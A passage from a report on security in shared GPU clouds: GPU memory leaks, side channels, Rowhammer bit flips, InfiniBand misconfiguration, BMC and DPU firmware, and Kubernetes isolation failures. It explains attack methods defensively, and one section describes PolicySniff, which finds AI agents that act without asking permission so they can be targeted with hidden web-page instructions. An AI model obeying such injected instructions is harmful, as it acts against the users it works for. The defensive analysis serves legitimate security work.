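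| Cores | Shared in turn | Shared at the same time | Separate |
| Main data cache | Shared | Shared | Separate portions |
| Address-translation cache | Shared | Shared | Last level shared |
| GPU memory | Same chips | Same chips | Separate memory channels |
| Driver | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Connection to the host's processor | Shared | Shared | Shared |

MIG separates the parts of the GPU that hold customers' data, so it is the best of the three for customers who don't trust one another. But they still share enough of the GPU for one customer to detect another's activity.

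### Memory that nobody cleared

If a GPU gives memory to a new program without clearing it, that program may be able to read data left by the previous one. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw of this kind in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It affected local memory, a small, fast working area inside the GPU. An attacker's program only had to allocate local memory and copy whatever was already in it.

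On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 MB of data for each question a user asked a 7-billion-parameter language model, enough to reconstruct the answer. NVIDIA's GPUs did not have the flaw, so it mattered less for rented training machines than for phones and laptops.

In 2026 the same kind of mistake exposed real customers of a cloud service, this time through software. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. Cloudflare was using GLM-5.3 for inference (running a finished model to answer requests), not training.

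A language model stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, explains that Cloudflare used two groups of GPUs. One group read the prompt, filled the cache and sent it over the network to the other group, which wrote the answer. To save time, the software reused memory pages without clearing them first.

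Cloudflare had set the model to accept up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the first group's cache had room for only 681,280. The company knew this and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang rejected them internally and replaced each one with a one-token placeholder, but let the request continue. The first group therefore wrote only one page of cache, while the second group read every page reserved for the long prompt, most of which still held data from other customers' requests.

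The customer received a fluent answer containing pieces of other people's text, with no error message. Cloudflare's tests before launch had checked speed and status codes but not the content of the answers. Another SGLang user had reported the bug on July 6 but described it as nonsense output, not as a data leak.

The problem lasted from August 27 to September 9 and affected 155 responses. According to Baba Aissa (2026), in *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu*, an outside researcher warned Cloudflare on September 8, so the company fixed the bug within about a day. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited it deliberately.

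A driver that clears memory when it passes from one program to another couldn't have prevented this, because all the requests belonged to one program. Training services that handle several customers in a single process, as Tinker does, depend on the same kind of bookkeeping. SGLang's developers have since found related bugs in default settings dating back to early 2025. For example, if a user cancelled a request while the first group was still sending data, the late data could land in another request's cache. SGLang now has a checksum that detects incorrect cache data, but it is off by default because it takes extra time.

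### PAGE404 and the shared counters

A side channel lets an attacker learn what a victim is doing without reading the victim's memory. The attacker measures how their own program behaves and infers the victim's activity from that.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two side channels between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins a 72-core Arm processor to a GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The hardware therefore counts how often GPU programs access each region of the processor's memory. After 256 accesses, it alerts the driver, which moves a 64-kilobyte page from that region into GPU memory.

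The GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory. When a set is full, a newly accessed region takes over an existing counter, and the old count is lost.

Two cooperating programs in different partitions can use this as a covert channel. The receiver accesses one of its own pages almost 256 times, then pauses. The sender accesses enough of its own memory to take over the receiver's counter if it wants to send a 1, and does nothing if it wants to send a 0. The receiver then makes its last few accesses and checks whether its page has moved. The bit was 0 if the page moved; otherwise the counter must have restarted, so the bit was 1.

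This channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two sets of counters raised the rate to 15,500, with about 5% errors.

The other channel uses the driver, which moves pages one step at a time and often has to wait while it handles other customers' memory operations. A spy can therefore detect a neighbour's activity from delays in moving the spy's own pages. Two cooperating programs communicated at about 8,100 bits per second this way, but the method worked in only about half of the runs. It is mainly useful against a victim who isn't cooperating.

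For these tests, the researchers recorded the delays each program caused, usually 100 times per program. They then trained a classifier to recognise the programs from new recordings of 8 to 50 seconds.

| What the spy tried to identify | Number of choices | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA sample programs | 25 | About 94% | 4% |
| Language models answering prompts | 20 | Up to 94% | 5% |
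| The same models, on a different provider's machine | 20 | 72% | 5% |
| Benchmark programs that used only the processor | 25 | Up to 89% | 4% |
| GPU calculations, identified through the counters | 10 | About 94% | 10% |

Accuracy would be lower in practice, since the spy always chose from a short list of programs it had already recorded. In the test that used the counters, the researchers had also changed the victim programs to use the processor's memory, and the programs wouldn't have affected the counters otherwise.

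The result for programs that never use the GPU is surprising, and the paper doesn't fully explain it. The paper attributes it to a memory lock in Linux, but Linux has a separate lock of this kind for each process, so it isn't obvious how one customer's lock would delay another customer's page.

The researchers also estimated how much text a small language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They tested only 20 prompts, one at a time. A busy service processes many requests together, which would make the estimate much harder.

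NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but doesn't consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink, the fast connection between the GH200's processor and GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues argue that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, and that customers on a machine with several GH200 modules could still affect one another through the driver.

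The researchers are right about NVLink, because the leaks come from the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse-grained fits the results so far, since a spy can recognise a model without learning anything about its weights. However, the researchers also propose a finer attack. One counter covers 2 MB of memory, which can include pages from different customers. A spy could therefore raise the counter close to 256, let the victim run, and then see how many more accesses it takes to move a page. The researchers estimate that this would give the victim's number of accesses to within 5%.

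The practical danger depends on whether providers rent MIG partitions of one GH200 to unrelated customers. NVIDIA's software for giving each customer a separate driver doesn't support the GH200's Arm processor, so these customers would have to use containers on a shared kernel. A malicious customer could then try a container escape instead, which, if it succeeded, would reveal far more than which model a neighbour is running.

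NVIDIA could fix the counter leak in future hardware by giving each partition its own counters. The driver leak is harder to fix because separate drivers would still need a common manager, which might also cause measurable delays.

### Other side channels

PAGE404 followed earlier attacks on MIG. It cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that partitions share the last level of the address-translation cache, and Gu and colleagues, who found some leakage between the supposedly separate portions of the data cache. Another group used congestion on NVLink to infer how several GPUs were communicating. That method requires the attacker to saturate the link, which is difficult on a GH200, whose link carries 900 gigabytes per second.

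In *PolicySniff* (November 2026), Fu, Shao and colleagues used a side channel to learn a setting in an AI agent's instructions that determined whether the agent asked for permission before taking an important action. An attacker who knew which agents acted without asking could target them with malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents.

The agent used a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The agent's instructions affected which parts ran, and this changed the timing of the attacker's own small GPU program. On one A100, an older data-centre GPU, the attacker identified the setting with 94.17% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

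The attacker had to know both possible settings and the exact task, and needed a GPU with no third customer on it. The measurements slowed the victim agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. The attacker and the agent shared either a whole GPU or a single MIG partition. Fu and colleagues needed a program that deliberately varied the board's power use to send information between partitions.

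### How much could a covert channel carry?

The rate of 8,500 bits per second is fast enough to steal some data, but far too slow to be practical for stealing a large model's weights. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. Transferring them at that rate would take about 132 million seconds, or a little over four years.

| What the sender transmits | Size | Time at 8,500 bits per second |
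|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds |
| Text from a training dataset | 1 MB | 16 minutes |
| A small LoRA adapter | 100 MB | 26 hours |
| Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | 140 GB | 4.2 years |
| Full training checkpoint of the same model | 980 GB | 29 years |

These times don't include correcting errors. At an error rate of 1.5%, a 256-bit key would arrive with about four wrong bits, so the sender would have to repeat it or add error-correcting data. Even if that tripled the time, sending the key would take less than a tenth of a second.

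A covert channel also needs a cooperating program on the victim's side. An attacker could put one there through a compromised package, but that package can already read the key and would normally send it over the internet. The covert channel is useful only if the victim has blocked outgoing traffic, and the attacker would then also have to rent a partition of the same GPU. Few attackers would go to that trouble, although a team that isolates its most valuable job from the internet might be worth the effort.

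Without a cooperating program, the leak is about 100,000 times slower than the covert channel. The spy in PAGE404 needed a 48-second recording to identify one language model out of 20, which reveals about 4.3 bits of information, or roughly 0.09 bits per second. The spy also can't choose what to learn.

### Flipping bits in a neighbour's memory

A customer can also damage a neighbour's data without having access to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row rapidly enough, charge can leak from nearby rows until some of their bits change, an effect called Rowhammer. It has affected ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs.

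Lin and colleagues tested an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that clouds also rent out, and were able to flip eight bits in the parts of memory they tested. Each flip required at least 12,300 accesses to one row between memory refreshes, which happened every 22 milliseconds. An attacker who shares the GPU in 250-millisecond turns therefore has about 11 refresh cycles per turn, which allows several attempts to flip a bit.

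The attacker first finds a weak bit in their own memory, then frees the block that contains it. The victim's program is likely to receive that block if the memory manager reuses freed memory immediately, as the popular one in this experiment does. The attacker then accesses the neighbouring rows until the bit flips.

One flipped bit can ruin a model by making a weight far too large. A common 16-bit number format uses five bits for the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

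The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models during inference. One model's accuracy fell from 80% to less than 0.1%, and the others did about as badly. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough. Flipping less important bits had almost no effect.

The standard defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair mistakes. On the A6000 it corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in tests by Lin and colleagues, and the extra bits take up about 6% of the memory.

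Three follow-up attacks, *GPUBreach* (2026), GeForge and GDDRHammer, used bit flips to change the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. All three gained control of the whole system. Error correction was still enough to stop them, but *GPUBreach* reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with it turned off by default.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) made the attack much stronger. Memory chips try to stop Rowhammer by monitoring for rows that programs access unusually often, so earlier attacks spent most of their time on decoy rows. The researchers worked out when the chip checks for these rows and spent the rest of the time on the rows that cause the damage.

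| Attack | Flipped bits per GB on an A6000 | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | No |

The flip rates come from tests with error correction turned off. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. When Lin and colleagues turned on error correction on the A6000, GPUThor still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until somebody reset it. With a typical repair time for cloud machines, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

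They also took over the host with error correction on. The correction system sometimes wrongly treated three bit flips in one block as a single error. When it did detect an error, programs could still use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped them. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. The test shows that a confined program can escape to the host, but the attacker had the GPU to themselves. Nobody has yet used the attack to alter a particular neighbour's data with error correction on.

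Error correction is still worth turning on, because it stops the weaker attacks and turns most of the others into crashes that administrators will notice. But customers don't always have that option. GPUThor used A4000, A4500 and A5000 GPUs rented from a cloud provider that didn't offer it.

The type of GPU matters more. GPUThor flipped bits on all four of those workstation models, but not on any of the newer models tested or any that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the A100 and H100. This is encouraging for large training runs, which mostly use HBM, although a stronger attack may still succeed against it. The four vulnerable models also don't support MIG, which would prevent one customer from reaching another's memory rows.

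### Do these attacks threaten training?

None of these experiments attacked a training run. Researchers choose inference partly because it is easier to attack. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a finished model's weights stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods, often on many rented machines. An attacker can collect the weights in pieces over several days and reassemble them. During training, the weights change at every step, so pieces collected an hour apart belong to different versions of the model.

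Jain and colleagues also argue that training usually happens on a few tightly controlled clusters. That's true of the largest developers, but much less true of a small team that trains an adapter on a rented fraction of a GPU.

Bit flips would probably also do less lasting damage in training. A weight that suddenly grew 65,536 times larger would usually cause a visible jump in the model's error, and the team could go back to an earlier checkpoint. A smaller change might disappear as training continued, or it might remain unnoticed in the finished model. These studies didn't test either case.

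PAGE404, PolicySniff and the bit-flip experiments tested attacks under laboratory conditions. The researchers controlled both the attacker and the victim, and did not have to find a stranger's job on a commercial platform. Only the Cloudflare leak exposed real customers' data, and it involved no attacker.

These attacks mainly concern small jobs, since large runs fill whole servers. A team renting part of a GPU can avoid most of the demonstrated attacks by choosing a MIG partition on a GPU with HBM, inside its own virtual machine. A neighbour may still be able to tell that a job is running, and perhaps what kind, but nobody has used these side channels to read the job's data.

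## What stays shared when a customer rents whole servers?

A customer who rents whole servers does not share them with other customers who could attack it from the same machine. Nanos and colleagues say the largest AI developers rent bare metal partly because shared hosts separate customers poorly.

A bare-metal customer has administrator rights on the physical server and can immediately try to send commands to its firmware, whereas a customer in a virtual machine usually has to break out of it first. The fabric, storage and management network also remain shared, and somebody else will rent the server later.

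### How InfiniBand separates customers

Many training clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, which lets one server read or write another's memory directly. Each switch adds only about 500 nanoseconds of delay. Oracle, which rents out bare-metal GPU clusters, explains that InfiniBand's designers built it for supercomputers, which many people share but one organisation runs, and where hostile users are not the main worry.

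A program called the subnet manager finds every device on the fabric and configures it. It sends its instructions over the same fabric that carries customers' data, so a customer with administrator rights can try to send instructions too.

Partitions separate customers' network traffic. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the top bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Two members of a partition can communicate unless both are limited. The subnet manager gives a list of each network card's partitions to the card and to the switch at the other end of the cable. The switch drops packets with a key for any other partition, even if the customer has tampered with the server.

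Every device also belongs to a default partition, through which the subnet manager reaches all of them. This is safe only if customers' machines are limited members, which can reach the subnet manager but not one another. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends this setting and a separate partition for each customer.

Other keys protect the network's configuration and the servers' memory.

| Key | What it controls | What can happen if it is missing or wrong |
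|---|---|---|
| Partition key (P_Key) | Which machines can exchange traffic | Customers can contact one another's machines |
| Management key (M_Key) | Changes to the settings of switches and network cards | A customer's server can reconfigure parts of the fabric |
| Subnet administration key (SA_Key) | Sensitive requests to the subnet manager | A customer can get a list of other machines |
| Remote memory key (R_Key) | Access to a region of a server's memory | Another machine may read or change that memory |

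None of these keys encrypts anything, so whoever controls a switch could read any data that the customer hasn't encrypted. NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide describes the keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptography. This contradicts NVIDIA's announcement of ready-made security profiles, in which the company writes that partitions leave customers "cryptographically and logically separated".

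Partitions also depend on identifying each machine correctly. The subnet manager identifies a network card by a 64-bit hardware number, and Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights can change that number. An attacker could copy the number of a card in someone else's partition. Even if the subnet manager detected the duplicate, it might disconnect both machines, including the innocent customer's. Oracle therefore records every card's number at the factory and gives the subnet manager a map of which card belongs at which port. If a number appears at the wrong port, only that port loses its connection.

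### Two misconfigured fabrics

The 2026 neocloud audit describes two clusters where the provider got these settings wrong. In the first, the provider had created a new partition but left the default partition active with full membership, and the SA_Key was also wrong. A standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which revealed other customers and the provider's internal partitions. Nanos and colleagues stopped the test there and told the provider to delete the default partition key and change the SA_Key.

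This test appears to date from November 2025. The provider's marketing team later said engineers had fixed the keys by the end of that year. The team also asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword the finding.

In the second cluster, the customer's four servers were correctly set up as full members of their own partition, but they were also full members of the default partition, which contained every machine on the fabric. The customer could find 80 nodes, yet its own four servers couldn't reach one another in a basic InfiniBand connection test. The provider hadn't set an M_Key either. It said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing their setup.

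A customer would soon have noticed that its servers couldn't communicate. The fault in the first cluster could have lasted much longer, since an extra open partition doesn't slow down anyone's job.

Both faults exposed machine names and the network's layout. The audit reports no access to training data, weights or memory through either fault, and reading another server's memory would also have required that server's R_Key. But full members of the same partition can send each other traffic, so an attacker could have used the exposed names to look for vulnerable services on other customers' machines. The missing M_Key was potentially worse, because an M_Key protects the fabric against changes by a customer's server.

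Ethernet clusters can start out safer than InfiniBand clusters. In Oracle's Ethernet clusters, a server cannot access the fabric until a system outside the fabric has authenticated it, and the switch then connects it only to its assigned cluster. InfiniBand has no equivalent check at the port, because a card must communicate with the subnet manager over the fabric before it can work normally.

Providers can still misconfigure Ethernet. The audit found front-end networks without any VLANs or VXLANs, the virtual networks that serve as Ethernet's partitions. But more engineers know how to secure Ethernet. NVIDIA admits that InfiniBand's isolation features "remain underutilized" because fewer people understand them. Only the strictest of NVIDIA's three ready-made profiles turns on the full set of management keys.

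Automatic checks would help with both technologies. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes a program that compares each machine's actual partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds by default. The program raises a security alert if a customer's machine has full membership of the default partition, which was the mistake in both audit cases.

### Shared storage

Storage needs the same separation. Nanos and colleagues found storage servers that didn't properly check which customer could open which volume. They also found customers who could reach the physical storage network underneath the virtual one that should have contained them.

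A bare-metal customer can change any name or user ID that its own server presents. The storage system therefore has to identify customers by something they can't alter, such as a secret credential or the network port they use. A team can limit the damage if this check fails by encrypting checkpoints before saving them, provided it keeps the key somewhere else.

### The management controller

Every server of this kind contains a second, smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory, operating system and network access, and it runs even when the rest of the server is off. Administrators use it to restart the server, view its screen, load a new operating system and update its firmware, the software built into the hardware. Reinstalling the server's operating system rewrites its disks but not the BMC's storage chip.

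In February 2019 the firmware-security company Eclypsium published an experiment called Cloudborne, which tested what happens to that chip between customers. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer service. They changed one bit in a comment inside the BMC firmware with an ordinary update tool, as any customer could have. They also added a BMC administrator account and then returned the server.

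The data centre had few servers of that type, so after several more rentals the researchers got the same one back and recognised it by its serial number. IBM had removed the extra account, but the altered firmware was still there. The BMC had also kept the same root password and its old logs.

The changed bit was harmless, but malicious firmware could have reached the next customer in the same way. IBM rated the problem low severity and began to fix it, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating is more convincing because a BMC can read the server's memory and send data out through its own network connection.

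A BMC that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer should prevent this, but Supermicro, which made the server in Eclypsium's test, has struggled to get the check right. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, reports that the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix for a flaw disclosed in January 2025. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another bypass, which worked because a later fix was also incomplete.

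Bare-metal customers may not need to exploit a flaw to control the BMC. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that OpenBMC, a widely used open-source system for BMCs, accepts commands from the server's administrator through an internal channel that requires no password and gives full rights. OpenBMC has a filter for this channel, but someone has to turn it on.

A customer who controls a BMC can use its network connection to look for other BMCs. If the provider has put all its BMCs on one open network, the customer may reach those in other customers' servers. The audit found that customers could reach some BMC networks and, through them, information about other customers.

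An attacker on such a network has many flaws to try. Moore reports 123 confirmed findings in remote-management equipment from 31 manufacturers, 23 of them rated high or critical. Moore also scanned 130,448 devices on companies' internal networks. The share that an attacker could easily exploit without a password rose from 8.3% to 29.2% once the scan included the new findings. The scan covered corporate networks in general, so the rate at GPU clouds could be quite different. At least one BMC flaw has already been used in real attacks. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that it was the first BMC flaw to enter the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

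IPMI, a common protocol for managing BMCs, has an older weakness. Before a user logs in, it sends out a value computed from the password, and an attacker can test guesses against that value offline. BTW Media reports that researchers at Lava recovered the factory passwords of two servers this way, at a GPU provider that had left the servers' BMCs open to the internet. The researchers didn't log in, and they say the provider has since fixed the problem.

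Moore mainly advises turning off IPMI where possible, disabling the internal channel from the server, and giving each BMC its own virtual network. The separate networks matter most to other customers because they stop an attacker from moving from one BMC to the next.

### The computer on the network card

Many GPU servers contain a third computer, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and Linux system. It typically handles internet and storage traffic. Providers use it to keep customers separate because it can filter a server's traffic without relying on the server's own operating system, where the customer could change the rules.

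This protection depends on how the provider configures the card. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* lists the default mode for DPU models as "host-trusted", which lets the server's administrator also manage the card. That is reasonable in a company's own data centre, where the same staff run both. On a rented bare-metal server, the customer is the administrator, so the default gives the customer control of the card that is meant to contain them.

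The server reaches the card's processor through a connection called RShim. In the default mode, the server can use RShim to restart that processor or install a complete new system on the card. A customer could therefore remove the rules that confine the customer's traffic, or leave altered software on the card for the next customer.

Nanos and colleagues looked for RShim at only a handful of providers and found it available on at least one server. They don't report using it to take over a card. The finding is evidence of a dangerous configuration at one provider, but it gives little indication of how common the problem is.

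NVIDIA's zero-trust mode closes RShim and stops the server from changing the card's firmware. According to *mlxprivhost*, NVIDIA's guide to the tool that sets this mode, closing RShim requires a power cycle, while the other restrictions take effect immediately. A provider that skips the power cycle may think the card is secure while RShim is still open.

Small neoclouds that followed Patel and Nishball's advice to leave out such cards don't have this problem, but they need to use their switches to enforce all the boundaries.

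### Cleaning a server for the next customer

A provider should assume that a departing customer changed everything they could. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* explains how the company's Infra Controller, a program for managing bare-metal servers, prepares a machine for reuse. The program restarts the server from a separate cleaning image and disconnects it from the old customer's networks. It then erases the disks, cleans up the InfiniBand settings and checks the hardware against an inventory. If a step fails, the server stays out of use until somebody fixes the problem or approves an exception.

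| Part | What may remain | What the provider should do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Data, checkpoints and credentials | Run the drives' secure-erase command | The erase fails and staff reuse the server anyway |
| Main memory | Data from the last job | Have the firmware overwrite it at restart, or cut the power | NVIDIA's program checks that the overwrite is switched on, not that it happened |
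| BMC | Altered firmware, accounts, passwords and logs | Reinstall the firmware, delete accounts and logs, change passwords | Malicious firmware fakes the update |
| DPU | Altered firmware or operating system | Reinstall both | Staff reinstall only the server |
| Fabric | Old partition memberships and keys | Remove the memberships and replace the keys | The server stays in the old customer's partition |

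NVIDIA's routine is weakest on firmware. The program compares firmware versions with the approved ones, but fully reinstalling firmware is a manual step that NVIDIA recommends only where a site's own policy requires it. A version check would have missed the altered firmware in Cloudborne, because the alteration was a single bit in a comment and left the version number unchanged.

Even reinstalling the firmware can fail to remove malware. Moore cites iLOBleed, malware discovered in 2021 in the BMCs of HPE servers, which reported updates as installed without installing them and stayed in place. A provider therefore needs a way to replace the firmware without relying on the old firmware.

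After cleaning, the provider needs evidence that the server starts only the expected software. Measured boot supplies some of it, using a security chip called a TPM. At each stage of startup, the running software computes a hash of the next component and sends it to the TPM before starting that component. The TPM joins this measurement to the value already in one of its registers and stores a hash of the result:

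new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Software can add measurements but can't set the register directly, so malicious code that starts later can't erase the record of itself. The TPM signs the final values, and a separate verifier compares them with the expected ones.

NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* describes several limits of the method. Infra Controller takes its expected values from a server's first startup and assumes the server was clean then. The method covers the main startup firmware but isn't suitable for monitoring other firmware, so it wouldn't have detected the altered BMC in Cloudborne. It also doesn't cover DPUs, which have no TPM. Legitimate updates also change the values, and an administrator who tires of approving them can set the program to accept everything.

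If manufacturers publish the correct measurements, operators can rely less on the first startup having been clean. NVIDIA (2025) provides reference values for the early firmware and the Secure Boot policy, but not for the bootloaders. In newer equipment, more components can provide their own measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, parts of its GB200 switch systems have their own keys for signing measurements.

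Infra Controller sends its evidence to the provider, so a customer still has to trust the provider's account of it. Mosayyebzadeh, Rudolph and colleagues (2019) built a prototype bare-metal cloud called Bolted to reduce that dependence. Customers with sensitive work could choose stronger protection and rely much less on the provider, without adding overhead for other customers.

### What a customer can check from inside

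To check how well the network isolates their servers, a customer can start with the partition list on each InfiniBand card, where 0xffff means full membership of the default partition and 0x7fff means limited membership. Standard InfiniBand tools can also list the machines a server can see. A customer who rents four servers should not see 80 machines on that list.

On servers with a BlueField card, the customer can look for an RShim device in the operating system. The customer can also check whether the BMC accepts commands from the server without a password, and whether the disks or BMC logs still contain traces of an earlier customer. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that checks software versions against security bulletins in a few minutes, but the program covers only a small part of the company's full audit.

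The customer should run these checks on every server, because one may be misconfigured even if the others aren't. If the checks reveal another customer's machines, it should stop and tell the provider, as Nanos and colleagues did when they saw the 532 endpoints.

Bad results are more informative than good ones because a customer can't inspect the subnet manager's full configuration or the storage system from its own servers, and malicious BMC firmware can return false answers. Before signing a contract, the customer should ask how the provider reinstalls BMC and DPU firmware between customers, and request records showing that the provider did so on the servers the customer will receive.

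## How do a platform's own services expose one customer to another?

A customer can inspect its own servers but not the platform's control plane. Even customers who rent whole servers depend on the control plane, so a mistake in it can expose them without anyone escaping a container or tampering with a network card.

### What Kubernetes does

Many GPU platforms build their control plane on Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node.

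When a team submits a job that needs eight GPUs, the request goes to the API server, a program that receives every instruction for the cluster. The server checks the team's credential and whether the rules allow the request, then records the job in a central database. A scheduler picks a node with eight free GPUs. On that node, a program called the kubelet fetches the passwords and keys the job needs and starts the container.

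The central database holds credentials for jobs all over the cluster. Kubernetes divides its records into namespaces, and a platform can restrict each customer to its own. But a namespace mainly controls permissions. Containers from different namespaces can run on the same node, and they can contact one another over the network unless the platform adds rules against it.

Each node has its own credential, which the kubelet uses to communicate with the API server. Under the standard rules, this credential gives access only to the secrets of containers assigned to that node. A thief who steals it therefore gets the secrets of every customer on the node, whether there is one or ten. The damage can spread further if the node also runs a management program with rights over the whole cluster, because the thief can then get that program's credential too.

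| Credential | What its holder can normally do | Who is exposed on a shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account limited to one namespace | Start jobs and read secrets in that namespace | One customer |
| Node credential | Read the secrets of containers on that node | Every customer on the node |
| Account of a program that manages GPU drivers | Change software on every GPU node | Every customer who uses those nodes |
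| Cluster administrator | Read every secret and run anything on any node | Every customer on the cluster |
| Administrator account shared by several clusters | The same on each cluster | Every customer on all of them |

An attacker with an administrator's credential can bypass the isolation between customers. On Kubernetes, the attacker can start a container with the host's whole disk attached, which gives access to the host without a container escape. If the control plane can run programs inside every customer's virtual machine, the attacker can do so too. The attacker can also change the network rules and, on some platforms, the fabric's partition keys, which are set through the same management system.

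### A takeover between two customers

The 2026 neocloud audit found one provider where several control-plane mistakes combined. The provider used vCluster, an open-source program that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster. The customers' containers still ran on the same nodes, and the customers shared parts of the underlying control plane.

Nanos and colleagues first noticed that their account could see other customers' namespace names, the labels on nodes and the resources of the physical hosts. This led them to look further, and they found that machines were passing between customers without being reinstalled. They also found three more serious faults.

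All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including NVIDIA's GPU Operator. If the container toolkit was equally old, it lacked the fixes for every toolkit flaw since September 2024. The provider also did not block network traffic between customers by default, so one customer's program could contact services that another had meant to keep private. Every node's kubelet, which can run commands in any container on that node, was available at a public internet address. A kubelet should require a credential before running commands, but there is no good reason to expose it to the whole internet.

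Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code in that customer's environment. They built a working attack for one of these ways in an afternoon. The provider then gave them a second account, and they ran their own code in it from the first. This proved that the barrier between customers had failed. However, the testers owned both accounts, and the audit reports no sign that a criminal had used the same method.

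The other customers on the cluster were real, however, and one was a well-known company that sold access to open models, including through the marketplace OpenRouter. An attacker on the cluster could have read the prompts people sent to those models and might have changed the answers. If a false answer went to a coding agent that runs commands without asking, the agent's user could lose control of their computer because of a fault at a GPU provider they had never heard of.

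The testers had to follow up several times over a few months before the provider fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

The company behind vCluster replied on September 10 with *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), which explains that the provider had used Shared Nodes, an arrangement that is acceptable inside one company. For customers who need strong separation, the company's documentation recommends Private Nodes, where each customer's machines belong only to that customer's cluster. The company stresses that giving each customer a separate control plane doesn't stop a container escape on a node that two customers share. Even Private Nodes need separate networks to work properly.

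This is a fair defence of the software, and SemiAnalysis also blamed the provider. But Private Nodes only became generally available in August 2025. If vCluster was as old as everything else on the cluster, the provider was running a version that didn't offer them. The provider could have avoided the problem by giving each customer an ordinary cluster on separate machines, though this takes more work to run. By 2026 it could also have upgraded.

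vCluster has a commercial interest here, since it sells tools for setting up the safer arrangement. It also admits that customers had been asking for more than its software was designed to do. It built vCluster in 2021 for large companies' internal use, and CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, used Shared Nodes in an early version of its service. CoreWeave later spent years building its own replacement.

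### A dashboard that separated customers only on screen

The audit's second control-plane case involved monitoring. Providers collect measurements from every machine to detect failures and to show customers how their jobs are doing. One provider showed customers these measurements through Grafana, a charting program that took its data from a database called Prometheus.

When Nanos and colleagues first opened their dashboard, it showed their own four servers and one machine that belonged to someone else. They told the provider. They later found that Grafana displayed each customer's information separately, but their dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every customer's logs and metrics. The database itself did not separate customers' data, so anyone who used the key to query it directly could bypass the dashboard's restrictions.

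The testers tried this and could see data from banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where they were testing. The provider fixed the problem within a week, and the testers confirmed the repair.

The data they describe was mostly measurements and names, with no model weights or training data. It included how busy each GPU was, the size of each directory, project names and how many requests customers' models were answering. Some of it concerned resellers' customers, who had no direct relationship with the provider.

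An attacker could still learn a lot from these measurements. A project name can reveal what a company is working on, and activity figures show when it starts a large training run. The measurements also included firewall and switch data, and they revealed machines whose administration page may have had a known flaw. An attacker could have used that information to find other customers' machines to target. The testers didn't try to exploit the flaw because they had no machine of their own running the same software.

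To fix this kind of fault, the database, or a service in front of it, has to limit each customer's key to that customer's records on every request. Correcting what the dashboard displays doesn't fix it. Standard Prometheus has no permissions for individual customers, so a provider needs to add a service that enforces them or run a separate database for each customer. Nanos and colleagues also criticise providers whose employees can get privileged access to customers' logs without the customers' permission.

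### Keys to customers' machines

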